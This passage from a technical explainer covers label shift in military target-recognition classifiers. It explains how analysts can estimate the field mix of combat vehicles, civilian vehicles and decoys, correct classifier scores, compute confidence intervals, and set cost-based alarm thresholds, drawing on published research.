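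A milder version is enough to mislead an analyst. Suppose there are 200 combat vehicles and 9,800 civilian vehicles, and about 7% of the civilian vehicles are trucks with the same score distribution as combat vehicles. The false positive rate is again about 8%. The best mixture fits the scores perfectly, but it gives a combat vehicle share of 8.7% instead of the true 2%.

| | Alarms from combat vehicles | Alarms from civilian vehicles | Civilian share of alarms |
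|---|---|---|---|
| What the best mixture implies | 781 | 183 | 19% |
| What is true | 180 | 784 | 81% |

An exact match is an extreme case. The scores of real trucks would more likely fall between those of cars and tanks, and with enough data the test could detect the poor fit. But the more the trucks look like combat vehicles, the more dangerous they are and the less likely the test is to detect them.

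Comparing the images themselves can help. Roschewitz and colleagues combined both approaches on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Their method first tests for any change. If it finds one, it estimates the new class proportions, resamples the reference images to match and tests again. If the difference disappears, the change was in proportions; otherwise it involves appearance. They compared the images using features from a neural network trained without labels.

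The tests on scores detected less than 5% of changes in the proportion of female patients within a class of chest X-rays. Tests on the image features detected 85% of these changes with 250 images and all of them with 1,000. With 1,000 images, the full method correctly identified 95% of pure changes in class proportions and 85% of cases in which both proportions and appearances had changed. These results are good, but the researchers created the shifts by resampling hospital data.

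In the truck example, an image test could detect that the vehicles look different even though their scores do not. But it will also detect changes that don't affect the classifier, and an operator can't use it to work out how many alarms are wrong.

### What only labels can settle

More unlabelled data would not remove this ambiguity. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that two different field conditions can produce exactly the same unlabelled images. In the proof, one group of images belongs to different classes under the two conditions. A method that uses only the images must behave the same way under both, so it cannot be both reliable and precise in each. The result applies when the shift can take any form, and the problem does not arise if label shift is known to hold.

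In the truck example, a few labels would be enough to tell the two explanations apart. Analysts could identify the objects behind 30 randomly chosen alarms. They would expect about 24 to be civilian vehicles if the trucks were causing the extra alarms, and about 6 if there were more combat vehicles. To check the false positive rate, they could identify 200 civilian vehicles chosen at random from everything the classifier processed. They would expect 4 alarms at the old rate of 2% and 16 at 8%. Both samples need to be random, because a sample of the vehicles that were easiest to identify would probably underrepresent the confusing ones.

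Han and colleagues studied a more demanding task, in which a classifier may give several labels, such as "combat vehicle or decoy", but must include the correct one for a set share of the objects in every class. With three classes, a required share of 90% and 95% confidence, their procedure needs at least 46 labelled field objects from each class to give a useful answer. If combat vehicles are 2% of objects, a random sample would need about 2,300 objects to include 46 of them. Halving the tolerated error in the classifier's thresholds roughly quadruples the number of labelled objects needed.

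### Covariate shift and weaker forms of label shift

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, shows that covariate shift can hold for the images but fail for a simpler representation of them. This makes it a fragile alternative to assuming label shift, even though the scores would need no correction under it. Label shift does not have this weakness, because if the images of each class keep their distribution, so do the scores and labels computed from them.

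Suppose "combat vehicle" alarms are correct 90% of the time when the image is clear and 50% of the time when it is blurred. In training, half of the alarms come from each kind of image, so 70% are correct. In the field, 90% of the alarms come from blurred images, so only 54% are correct. The label "combat vehicle" is therefore less reliable in the field, although its reliability for each kind of image has not changed.

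Tasche proves that a simplification is safe for every such change only if it keeps all the information in the image about the class. The proof covers changes in how often images occur, but not images that could never have occurred in training. A score equal to the true posterior meets this condition, but a bare label almost never does. An auditor who receives only labels can therefore use a confusion matrix under label shift but has no equally simple method under covariate shift. The lack of a simple method does not make covariate shift less likely, and in the prescreener example it holds by construction.

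Other researchers instead study relaxed label shift, in which the proportions may change by any amount and the appearance of each class may change by a small amount. *RLSbench* (Garg, Erickson and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 methods that adapt a classifier to new data without new labels. The study used 560 pairs of training and field data, including satellite images, and trained more than 30,000 models. The methods often helped when proportions stayed about the same, but most did worse than an unadapted classifier when proportions changed severely.

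Two additions often improved accuracy by 2 to 10 percentage points when the proportions changed greatly. One rebalanced the classes during training, using the classifier's own guesses for the field data. The other reweighted the final scores using an estimate of the proportions in the field. No method was best in every case, and Garg and colleagues measured success by accuracy, not by the share of alarms that were wrong.

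Estimates of the proportions can also become unreliable when appearances change. In *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023) found that many methods that estimate proportions well under label shift did not under other kinds of shift. None was robust to every kind they simulated.

Later work has looked for features that stay the same when the images do not. Generalized label shift assumes that there is some transformation h of the image for which

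p_train(h(x) | y) = p_field(h(x) | y).

Wu, Datta and colleagues (2024), in *Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation*, give the example of hospital scanners whose images differ in brightness and resolution. A good h would remove those differences and keep the signs of injury. Their network keeps learning from unlabelled images while in use, and they report gains about as large as earlier correction methods had achieved over no correction. Vaz and colleagues' test covers the case where h is the classifier's score. This is enough for correcting scores, because the images may change as long as the distribution of scores within each class stays the same.

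If the mix of objects changes and the prescreener then becomes stricter, the result is an example of factorizable joint shift, which combines label shift and covariate shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (Tasche, 2026) derives the posterior for this case, which implies that the analyst should correct the scores with the mix from before the stricter selection, not the mix that now reaches the classifier. The analyst cannot in general tell from unlabelled images how much of the change came from each cause, and so needs a further assumption or a record of what the engineers changed.

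### Choosing what to do

- Correct the proportions if the way objects reach the classifier gives no reason to expect changed appearances, the main vehicle types have their own test results, and a reweighted mixture fits the field scores. Even then, identify a small random sample of alarms and compare the share that is wrong with the predicted share.
- Collect labels if the checks disagree, or if the same unlabelled data fit both "more combat vehicles" and "more confusing civilian vehicles". Begin with randomly chosen alarms, which can settle that question fastest, then sample all objects to measure each row of the matrix. Until the labels arrive, use the worst row among the civilian types to predict alarms.
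- Retrain if labelled field data show that the appearance of a class has changed and there are enough examples to learn from. If the classifier still separates the classes well, measuring a new confusion matrix and recalibrating the scores may be enough. Either way, keep some labelled field objects out of training for the final test.
- Stop using the scores as probabilities if appearances have changed and nobody can obtain reliable labels in time, or if the field contains important object types that nobody has tested. Correcting the proportions in these cases would only make an unsupported number look more precise.

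## Estimating the field mix from unlabelled detections

If each class looks the same in the field as it did in testing, an analyst can estimate the field mix without identifying any of the objects. The analyst needs only the classifier's output for field detections (the objects passed to it) and its performance on labelled test data. For a rare class, however, the estimate is much less precise than one might expect from the number of detections.

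### Why counting labels fails

The share of objects that receive each label matches the true field mix only if each class's misses and false alarms are equal in number. In the example field mix, 2% of objects are combat vehicles, but the classifier labels 5.2% as combat vehicles because, per 10,000 objects, it raises 340 false alarms and misses only 20 combat vehicles.

If the only objects are combat and civilian vehicles, the share labelled "combat vehicle" is 2% plus 0.88 times the true share. That gives 2% when there are no combat vehicles and 46% when they are half of all objects. The labelled share matches the true share only when the true share is about 17%.

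Label counts also understate changes in the mix. If the share of combat vehicles halves from 2% to 1% while decoys stay at 3%, the share of objects labelled "combat vehicle" falls only from 5.2% to 4.3%.

### Inverting the confusion matrix

The confusion matrix predicts the label shares for any mix, so an analyst can work backwards from the observed shares to the mix. Let a, b and c be the unknown shares of combat vehicles, civilian vehicles and decoys. The example classifier labels 5.2% of field objects combat vehicles, 92.42% civilian vehicles and 2.38% decoys, so

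0.90a + 0.02b + 0.50c = 5.2%

0.06a + 0.97b + 0.05c = 92.42%

0.04a + 0.01b + 0.45c = 2.38%

The three shares add up to 100%. Replacing b with 100% − a − c in the equations for the combat and decoy labels leaves

0.88a + 0.48c = 3.2%

0.03a + 0.44c = 1.38%

Multiplying the upper equation by 0.44 and the lower by 0.48, then subtracting, gives 0.3728a = 0.7456%, so a = 2%. Then c = 3% and b = 95%, and all three values match the true field mix.

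For any number of classes, π = C⁻¹ℓ, where π is the mix, C is the confusion matrix with one column per true class, and ℓ is the list of label shares. Tasche lists the names "confusion matrix method" and "adjusted count" for this method, and machine-learning papers often call it black box shift estimation, after *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*. That paper acknowledges a 1966 forerunner in epidemiology, where the same problem arises in estimating how common a disease is from a screening test with known error rates.

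The method can work even if the classifier is inaccurate and its scores are badly calibrated. It only requires that the classifier's error rates are the same in the field as in testing and that every class in the field was also in the test data.

### Negative shares and nearly singular matrices

The equations have a single solution only if the matrix is invertible, meaning no class's row of label rates is a weighted combination of the other rows. In practice, a matrix that nearly fails this condition also causes problems.

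Suppose an opponent has better decoys, which the classifier labels as combat vehicles 88% of the time, civilian objects 7% and decoys 5%. For real combat vehicles, the figures are 90%, 6% and 4%. The matrix is still invertible, but the two classes now differ by only one or two percentage points in how often they receive each label, so solving for the mix magnifies errors in the observed label shares. If the observed share of decoy labels is off by 0.1 percentage points, the estimated share of combat vehicles is off by about 9 points. With the original decoys, the same error moves the estimate by 0.13 points.

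*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* suggests merging classes that the classifier cannot separate. If combat vehicles and decoys are merged in this example, a 0.1-point error in the decoy labels would move their combined share by only 0.2 points. Merging normally introduces some error, because the label rates of a merged class depend on the proportions inside it, but the error is small here because the two rows are almost the same. The analyst loses the distinction between a tank and a dummy, which the data could not support anyway.

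Sampling error can also produce impossible estimates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (Sipka, Sulc and Matas, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that is right 80% of the time for each of two classes and assigns every object in a small sample to the same class. The equations then give shares of 133% and −33%.

Small negative estimates are common when a class is rare. Suppose the example classifier processes 500 field objects and labels 20 of them combat vehicles and 16 decoys, when the expected numbers are 26 and 12. The estimated mix is then −0.5% combat vehicles, 95.4% civilian vehicles and 5.0% decoys. Roughly 9% of 500-object samples from the field mix would give a negative share of combat vehicles.

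One remedy is to set negative values to zero. Sipka and colleagues instead consider only mixes with no negative shares and choose the one that makes the observed label counts most likely. For the sample above, that mix is 0% combat vehicles, 95.4% civilian vehicles and 4.6% decoys. This method does not invert the matrix, so it also works when the matrix is singular, although several mixes may then fit equally well.

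The analyst should not use a zero produced in either way directly in Bayes' rule, because a base rate of zero would make every corrected score for "combat vehicle" zero, whatever the image showed. The sample is compatible with a small number of combat vehicles, so the analyst should use a range of base rates that includes small values above zero.

### Regularized estimates

Errors come from both the test data and the field data. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* estimates the ratio w of each class's field share to its training share and proves that, with high probability and given enough test data, the squared error is at most

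(constant / σ²) × (‖w‖² log n / n + k log m / m)

Here n is the number of labelled test objects, m the number of field objects, k the number of classes, and ‖w‖ the overall size of the ratios. The quantity σ is the smallest singular value of the matrix, which is close to zero when the matrix is nearly singular. A balanced training set tightens the bound by limiting how large the ratios can be. With three equal classes no ratio can exceed 3, whereas a class that made up 1% of training could have a ratio of 100.

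Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, accept some bias in return for a steadier estimate. They write the ratios as w = 1 + θ, so that θ = 0 means no change, and choose the θ that minimizes

‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ‖θ‖

In this formula, C holds the share of test objects with each combination of label and true class, and b is the difference between the label shares in the field and in testing. The penalty Δ keeps θ small unless the data clearly support a large change. The method then uses w = 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 (ignore the estimate) and 1 (apply it in full).

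In an experiment on handwritten digits, with 1,000 training images in which five of the ten digits were rare, the best value of λ, which sets how much of the estimated correction to apply, depended on the number of field images. Ignoring the estimate gave the most accurate classifier when there were fewer than about 10 field images. Partial correction was best between 10 and 500, and full correction above 1,000.

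These thresholds do not apply to rare combat vehicles. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also give a formula for when to apply the correction in full. For the example classifier with 1,000 test objects, the threshold is about 25 field objects, which would contain an expected 0.5 combat vehicles. The formula is for judging whether reweighting helps when training a new classifier, which is much easier than determining whether combat vehicles make up 1% or 3% of objects.

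Regularization also pulls the estimate towards the training mix, which in target recognition is usually artificial. With λ = 0.5, even perfect data from the example field mix would give an estimate of 17.7% combat vehicles, almost nine times the true share, with 64.2% civilian vehicles and 18.2% decoys. It would make more sense to pull the estimate towards an earlier one from the same area, or towards a range given by people who know the traffic.

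A Bayesian estimate of the field mix can use a Dirichlet distribution to describe how plausible each possible mix is before the data arrive. In the update formula from *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors*, a Dirichlet parameter of α for a class has the same effect as adding α − 1 imaginary objects of that class to the sample. Sipka and colleagues used α = 3 for every class, which favours even mixes. This often helped when the field mix was even, but in one test with an uneven mix, accuracy after correction fell from 82% to 73%.

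*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* estimates the parameters along with the mix instead of fixing them. On two large photograph collections, the method's error was up to 40% lower than that of earlier methods, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to quantify how much two distributions differ.

### Expectation maximization

A label discards much of what the classifier computed. Objects with scores of 0.51 and 0.999 may both be labelled "combat vehicle", although the second is much stronger evidence that combat vehicles are present. In 2002 Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker published a way to estimate the mix from the full scores, using a general statistical procedure called expectation maximization (EM). Their method starts from a guess at the mix, usually the training mix, and repeats two steps until the estimate stops changing.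 *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) sets out both steps.

The expectation step corrects each object's scores for the current guess π. If sᵢ(y) is the original score of object i for class y, the corrected score is

rᵢ(y) = [π(y) / p_train(y)] sᵢ(y) / Σₖ [π(k) / p_train(k)] sᵢ(k)

The sum in the denominator runs over all classes and makes the corrected scores add up to 1. The maximization step then takes the average corrected score for each class as the new guess, where N is the number of field objects:

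π_new(y) = (1/N) Σᵢ rᵢ(y)

The procedure also works with labels alone, if the analyst replaces each label with the class frequencies behind it in balanced test data. For the example classifier, objects labelled "combat vehicle" are combat/civilian/decoy 63.4/1.4/35.2% of the time. For the label "civilian vehicle" the frequencies are 5.6/89.8/4.6%, and for "decoy" they are 8/2/90%. Starting from equal thirds, the new share of combat vehicles is

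5.2% × 0.634 + 92.42% × 0.056 + 2.38% × 0.08 = 8.6%

| Pass | Combat vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Decoys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | 8.6% | 83.1% | 8.3% |
| 2 | 3.7% | 92.4% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 94.1% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 94.7% | 2.9% |
| 5 | 2.3% | 94.9% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 95.0% | 2.9% |
| 20 | 2.0% | 95.0% | 3.0% |

The estimate improves most in the first passes. After that, the estimated split between decoys and combat vehicles settles slowly because the classifier confuses the two. An analyst who stopped after five passes would overestimate the share of combat vehicles by about a sixth.

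Each pass of EM makes the observed data at least as likely as before. Alexandari and colleagues prove that the likelihood is concave, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a local peak below the highest one. The starting guess must give every class a share above zero, because a class that starts at zero stays there. Since the new shares are averages of probabilities, none can be negative. If a mix with no negative shares reproduces the observed label shares exactly, EM on the labels finds the same mix as inverting the confusion matrix. If none does, EM finds the constrained solution that Sipka and colleagues look for.

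### Why the scores must be calibrated

EM treats each score as a correct probability under the training mix, so it needs calibrated scores. For example, suppose a two-class classifier has a 90% detection rate and a 2% false positive rate, was trained on equal numbers of each class, and gives one score to all alarms and another to all other objects. The calibrated scores are then 0.978 for alarms and 0.093 for the rest. If the target class's true share in the field is 2%, EM recovers it from these scores. If the alarm score is 0.995 instead, EM estimates 3.7%.

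An error of less than two percentage points in one score has almost doubled the estimate. A score of 0.995 implies a likelihood ratio of 199 instead of the correct 45, so the procedure counts nearly all the alarms as real combat vehicles.

Alexandari and colleagues measured how much calibration helps on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. They used 8,000 held-out images for calibration and 8,000 with strongly changed proportions. With the network's raw scores, EM's typical error was about 0.9 percentage points per class, converted from their error in the ratios. Temperature scaling, which uses a single constant for all classes, barely reduced it. When they also added a separate constant for each class, the error fell to about 0.15 points. Matrix inversion with averaged scores had an error of about 0.3 points with or without calibration.

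The constants for each class matter because temperature scaling can leave a class's scores slightly too high or too low on average. EM averages scores, so this bias goes directly into the estimated mix. Alexandari and colleagues also recommend using the average calibrated score on held-out data as the training mix in the formula, because using the share of labels can make EM estimate a change in the mix when there was none. Sipka and colleagues got better results with averaged scores in most cases, but *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* reports smaller errors when its ratios used label counts.

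*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that EM and matrix inversion both find the mix that best reproduces the field distribution of some summary of the image. Matrix inversion uses the predicted label as this summary, and EM uses the full set of scores. Replacing a predicted label with the frequencies of the true classes among objects given that label is a form of calibration. The resulting probabilities are correct on average but very coarse, because they are the same for every object with the same predicted label.

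In one set of experiments, EM on predicted labels alone performed about as well as matrix inversion. EM on finely calibrated scores had a mean squared error two to ten times lower, depending on the size of the shift. The advantage therefore comes from the extra information in the scores rather than from EM itself.

Suppose the two-class classifier also distinguishes strong alarms from weak ones. Combat vehicles cause strong alarms 70% of the time and weak ones 20% of the time, while civilian vehicles cause them 0.1% and 1.9% of the time. The overall alarm rates are still 90% and 2%, but an analyst who uses the distinction can estimate the field mix as precisely as one who ignores it and has about 60% more field detections.

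To use it, the analyst has to know that civilian vehicles cause strong alarms 0.1% of the time. A test with 1,000 civilian vehicles would produce only one such alarm on average. Garg and colleagues split the error of EM in the same way, into one part that shrinks as field data accumulate and another that comes from miscalibration, which more field data do not reduce.

### Sampling error and confidence intervals

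With two classes, the estimated share of combat vehicles is

(alarm rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If the true share of combat vehicles is 2%, the detection rate 90% and the false positive rate 2%, the expected alarm rate is 3.76%. With 500 independent detections, the standard error of the alarm rate is √(0.0376 × 0.9624 / 500), or 0.85 percentage points. Dividing this by 0.88, the detection rate minus the false positive rate, gives a standard error of 0.97 points for the share of combat vehicles. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the estimate is 2% plus or minus 1.9 points.

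About 4% of alarms would be right at the lower end of that range (0.1%) and about 65% at the upper end (3.9%). An operator with an estimate from 500 detections would therefore still know little about how far to trust an alarm. Narrowing the range to half a percentage point on each side of the estimate would take about 7,200 detections.

Adding decoys as a third class widens the interval for 500 detections from 1.9 to 2.9 points on each side, because the analyst also has to separate decoys from combat vehicles. Repeated images of the same vehicle also widen the interval. If the 500 detections are 100 vehicles seen five times each, and the classifier gives a vehicle the same label every time, the two-class interval grows from 1.9 to about 4.2 points on each side.

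The symmetric formula becomes unreliable when alarms are few. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative for proportions, handles small counts better. For 19 alarms among 500 detections, it gives an alarm rate between 2.4% and 5.9%. Applying the formula above to both ends gives a combat vehicle share between 0.5% and 4.4%.

All of these intervals assume that the confusion matrix is exact. In reality the rates in it are estimates too. For two classes, the squared standard error is approximately

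[A(1 − A)/m + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/n₀ + π² d(1 − d)/n₁] / (d − f)²

A is the alarm rate, π the share of combat vehicles, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. m is the number of field detections, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of civilian and combat test vehicles. The table gives the resulting 95% margins for a true share of 2%.

| Test vehicles of each class | 500 field detections | 10,000 field detections | Unlimited field detections |
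|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±3.6 points | ±3.1 points | ±3.1 points |
| 1,000 | ±2.1 points | ±1.1 points | ±1.0 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.9 points | ±0.5 points | ±0.3 points |

If testers used only 100 civilian vehicles, months of field data might not be enough to distinguish a combat vehicle share (π) of 2% from zero. Nearly all of the remaining error comes from uncertainty in the false positive rate, because the variance of the estimated detection rate is multiplied by π², which is 0.0004 here. When combat vehicles are rare, testing more civilian vehicles therefore improves the estimate far more than testing more tanks.

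With three or more classes, a bootstrap is the simplest way to include both kinds of error. The analyst draws a new test set at random from the original one, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the matrix. The analyst then resamples the field detections in the same way and solves for the mix. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a spread of estimates, and the middle 95% of them form the interval. If the same vehicles appear several times, the analyst should draw whole vehicles rather than single images.

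Sipka and colleagues mention an earlier bootstrap method that discarded draws with negative shares. For a rare class, this removes low estimates and keeps high ones, which biases the result upwards. Constraining each draw to possible mixes avoids the need to discard any.

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* derives a theoretical lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates of the mix. This limit takes the classifier's probabilities as given, so it too leaves out errors from testing. No interval of this kind accounts for a failure of the label shift assumption. If the assumption fails, more data will only narrow the interval around the wrong answer.

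### Comparative tests

The comparisons described here use ordinary image collections, such as handwritten digits, small photographs, scenes, plants and medical images. None uses radar or aerial images of vehicles. The closest work is a 2001 paper by Latinne, Saerens and Decaestecker, who applied the EM correction to a remote sensing problem with several classes.

In most of the tests, the researchers create label shift artificially by drawing a random mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution and sampling images to match it. A parameter of 0.1 produces extreme mixes. In one ten-class example, a single class made up 44% of the images and three were practically absent. A parameter of 10 keeps the mix fairly even.

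*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* compares several methods in this way and introduces one called LEIP. LEIP first counts the labels of the objects with the most confident scores. It then goes through the remaining objects from most to least confident, corrects each one's scores using the mix counted so far, and adds the resulting label to the count. It then corrects all the scores with the final mix and counts the labels again. Because LEIP uses only the top label of each object, it depends less on exact calibration than EM does.

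The table shows CIFAR-10 results averaged over 50 random mixes. The errors are in percentage points per class, converted from the published errors in the ratios by taking each class as 10% of the training data. "Calibrated" means temperature scaling with an added constant for each class.

| Method | Extreme shift, 1,000 held-out images | Extreme shift, 4,000 | Mild shift, 1,000 | Mild shift, 4,000 |
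|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting labels | 2.3 | 2.2 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| Regularized matrix method | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| EM, uncalibrated | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| EM, calibrated | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| LEIP, calibrated | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.20 |

Counting labels was by far the worst method under extreme shift but the best under mild shift with 1,000 held-out images. The corrections introduce errors through the estimated matrix or the calibration, and these errors can be larger than the bias that the corrections remove. The effect was stronger on handwritten digits, where EM and the regularized method had errors about three times as large as counting did when only 500 held-out images were available.

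LEIP consistently but only modestly outperforms calibrated EM, and it can miss a rare class entirely. If none of the most confident labels is "combat vehicle", the starting share of combat vehicles is zero. The published formula then multiplies every later score for the class by zero, so the combat vehicle count stays at zero. This could well happen in a field mix with 95% civilian vehicles and only a few hundred detections.

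Better estimates of the field mix did not always improve the classifier. Under the most extreme shifts, correcting the scores raised accuracy slightly but lowered the average detection rate across classes.

Sipka and colleagues judged the methods by the classifier's accuracy after correction. They tested shifts from balanced training data to uneven field data and the reverse. The first direction is more relevant to target recognition. In that direction, accuracy on Places365, a collection of photographs of 365 kinds of scene, was 58% without correction, 81% with matrix inversion, 83% with EM and 88% when corrected using the true mix.

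On ImageNet, a large photograph collection, plain matrix inversion cut accuracy from 34% to 19%, whereas the constrained version with averaged scores raised it to 36%, close to the 37% achieved with the true mix. Calibration with a constant for each class lowered the accuracy of EM from 35% to 27%. Sipka and colleagues suspect that the constants overfit to errors in the held-out data.

They also tried two cases in which the proportions differed without artificial sampling. Correction with EM raised the accuracy of a classifier of 10,000 plant species from 38.0% to 41.4% on 2,072 images. The accuracy of a classifier trained on web images rose from 57.1% to 58.2% on ImageNet. These gains are much smaller than those in the best artificial tests, but they are probably a better guide to performance outside the laboratory. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues warn that their experiments do not establish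 how the correction performs on real data, which usually violate the label shift assumption to some degree.

### Which method to use

An analyst who receives only labels should estimate the mix using the confusion matrix and constrain the shares to be non-negative. EM on the labels applies this constraint automatically. Plain inversion of the matrix is still a useful check, since a strongly negative share suggests that the matrix does not fit the field data.

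EM will usually be more precise than the matrix method when full scores are available and there is enough held-out data from every class to calibrate them. The held-out civilian vehicles matter most, and they need to include the types most easily mistaken for combat vehicles. If there are few held-out civilian vehicles, the matrix method is safer.

Running both methods takes almost no extra effort. If label shift holds and the calibration is good, the two estimates should agree to within their sampling errors. A larger gap means that the scores are miscalibrated or that the appearance of some class has changed, and averaging the two estimates would hide the problem. Agreement is weaker evidence that the assumptions hold, because civilian vehicles that receive exactly the same scores as combat vehicles will bias both estimates equally.

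If combat vehicles are around 2% of objects and only a few hundred detections are available, neither method can give a useful single estimate. The analyst can instead calculate the alarms expected under a range of plausible mixes, or have people identify a random sample of objects. Waiting for more detections helps only while the mix stays the same. If the mix is changing, the analyst has to keep updating the estimate.

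The alarm calculation should use both ends of the estimate's interval, whichever method produced it. For 10,000 objects, none of them decoys, an interval of 0.1% to 3.9% for the share of combat vehicles means between 9 and 351 alarms on combat vehicles and roughly 190 to 200 on civilian vehicles.

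## Correcting the scores and setting the decision rule

An analyst who has estimated the proportion of each class in the field can correct every score the classifier has produced without changing the network. Choosing a label from the corrected scores also requires judging how bad each kind of mistake is. That judgement is hardest where combat vehicles are common, because there the correction also raises the combat-vehicle scores of civilian vehicles.

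### The correction formula

To correct the scores for any number of classes, the analyst multiplies each class score s(y) by the field share of that class over its training share. Dividing by the sum of the products makes the results add up to 1:

P_field(y | x) = s(y) × [p_field(y) / p_train(y)] / Σₖ s(k) × [p_field(k) / p_train(k)]

This is the expectation step of EM, using the final estimate of the mix instead of a guess. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls it prior probability adjustment. The table applies it to one object in the example field mix.

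| Class | Score | Field share / training share | Product | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combat vehicle | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.054 | 0.19 |
| Civilian vehicle | 0.08 | 2.85 | 0.228 | 0.80 |
| Decoy | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The object is now about four times as likely to be a civilian vehicle as a combat vehicle. The image still raised the probability of a combat vehicle from 2% to 19%.

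*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) tested the correction on artificial data with known true probabilities. Weights estimated from the data restored calibration almost as well as the true weights. Real networks need to be calibrated before the correction, for the reasons given in the discussion of EM.

### Reweighting or retraining

A developer could instead train a new network on images drawn in the field proportions. Sipka and colleagues compared the two approaches in experiments where they knew the field mix. One network was trained on equal numbers of small photographs from 100 classes, then tested on an uneven mix. Its accuracy was 63.8% without correction, 67.3% after retraining, and 70.6% after calibration and reweighting. When the training data were uneven and the field mix was even, retraining reduced accuracy. On ImageNet, accuracy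 fell from 34% to 30% with retraining but rose to 37% with reweighting. Sipka and colleagues retrained only once per data set, so small differences mean little, but reweighting was more accurate than retraining in every comparison when they took the training mix from the network's average scores.

Retraining on images in the example field mix would also bring back the class imbalance that balanced training sets avoid, since only one image in fifty would show a combat vehicle. Retraining also produces a new network whose error rates nobody has measured, and the developer would have to repeat it whenever the mix changed. It may still be necessary when a class has changed in appearance.

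### Carrying the uncertainty through

The corrected score is 0.19 if combat vehicles are exactly 2% of objects. If they could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, with decoys fixed at 3% and civilian vehicles making up the rest, the corrected score ranges from 0.10 to 0.38. An operator who sees only 0.19 can't tell that the probability could be half or twice that.

When several shares are uncertain, the analyst can find the lowest and highest corrected scores by trying only the extreme combinations of shares, because combinations in between cannot give a more extreme score. Uncertainty about the decoy share has little effect on the score of the object above, which hardly resembles a decoy. It has more effect on an object with scores of 0.60 combat, 0.02 civilian and 0.38 decoy. If combat vehicles are 2% of objects, this object's corrected combat score is 0.28 when decoys are 3% of objects and 0.18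 when they are 10%.

### A threshold based on the costs of errors

Suppose that missing a combat vehicle costs one unit and a wrong alarm costs c units. For an object whose corrected combat score is p, raising an alarm has an expected cost of c × (1 − p), and raising none has an expected cost of p. An alarm is therefore cheaper when

p > c / (1 + c)

If a false alarm and a miss are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false alarm is 12 times as bad as a miss, a ratio chosen only for illustration, the threshold is 12/13, or about 0.923. If false alarms on civilian vehicles and decoys have separate penalties, the rule multiplies p, the probability that the object is a combat vehicle, by the penalty for a miss, and compares the result with the sum of each other class's probability times its own penalty.

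The same rule can use the likelihood ratio directly. For two classes, with π as the share of combat vehicles, it raises an alarm when

likelihood ratio > c × (1 − π) / π

In *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, Alsulaimawi (2026) proves that estimated likelihood ratios stay valid when class proportions or costs change, so only the decision threshold has to change. The proof depends on the network estimating probabilities well.

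The two-class classifier with strong and weak alarms, introduced in the discussion of EM, shows how the threshold works.

| | Strong alarm | Weak alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of combat vehicles | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Share of civilian vehicles | 0.1% | 1.9% | 98% |
| Likelihood ratio | 700 | 10.5 | 0.10 |
| Corrected score if combat vehicles are 2% of objects | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
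| Corrected score if they are 60% | 0.999 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

When combat vehicles are 2% of objects, only strong alarms exceed the threshold of 0.923. Per 10,000 objects, dropping the weak alarms reduces the alarms on civilian vehicles from 196 to about 10 and raises the number of missed combat vehicles from 20 to 60. If combat vehicles are less than about 1.7% of objects, even strong alarms fall below the threshold, and the rule with the lowest expected loss is to raise no alarms. If they are more than about 53%, weak alarms also exceed the threshold.

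Changing the rule also changes the confusion matrix. Dropping weak alarms lowers the detection rate from 90% to 70% and the false positive rate from 2% to 0.1%. An evaluator who predicts alarm counts for a corrected system has to use the new rates. Stored scores from the original test are enough to calculate them.

*Bayesian Sensor Fusion for Minimum-Cost I.D. Declaration* (Ralston, 1999) applied this kind of threshold to aircraft for the US military's air and missile defence organization. The study combined four hypothetical sources of identification, such as visual observation and replies to electronic queries, and used five labels from "hostile" to "friend". When 90% of aircraft were friendly, the rule labelled an aircraft "hostile" only if its readings had a likelihood ratio of at least 81. This threshold was the ratio of friendly to hostile aircraft (9) multiplied by a factor from the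 assumed costs (also 9). The rule labelled 13% of hostile aircraft and 0.06% of friendly ones "hostile". Most of the other hostile aircraft were labelled "unknown-assume enemy", which would not normally lead to an attack.

With 99% friendly aircraft, the required likelihood ratio rises to 891, but the strongest combined evidence of a hostile aircraft that these sources could produce has a ratio of only 270. The rule with the lowest expected penalty was then never to declare an aircraft hostile. Four years before the shootdowns in Iraq, Ralston suggested using the method to study the rules in existing systems, including Patriot. At the Defense Science Board's ratio of 4,000 friendly objects to one enemy object, the same invented penalties for errors would require a likelihood ratio of 36,000.

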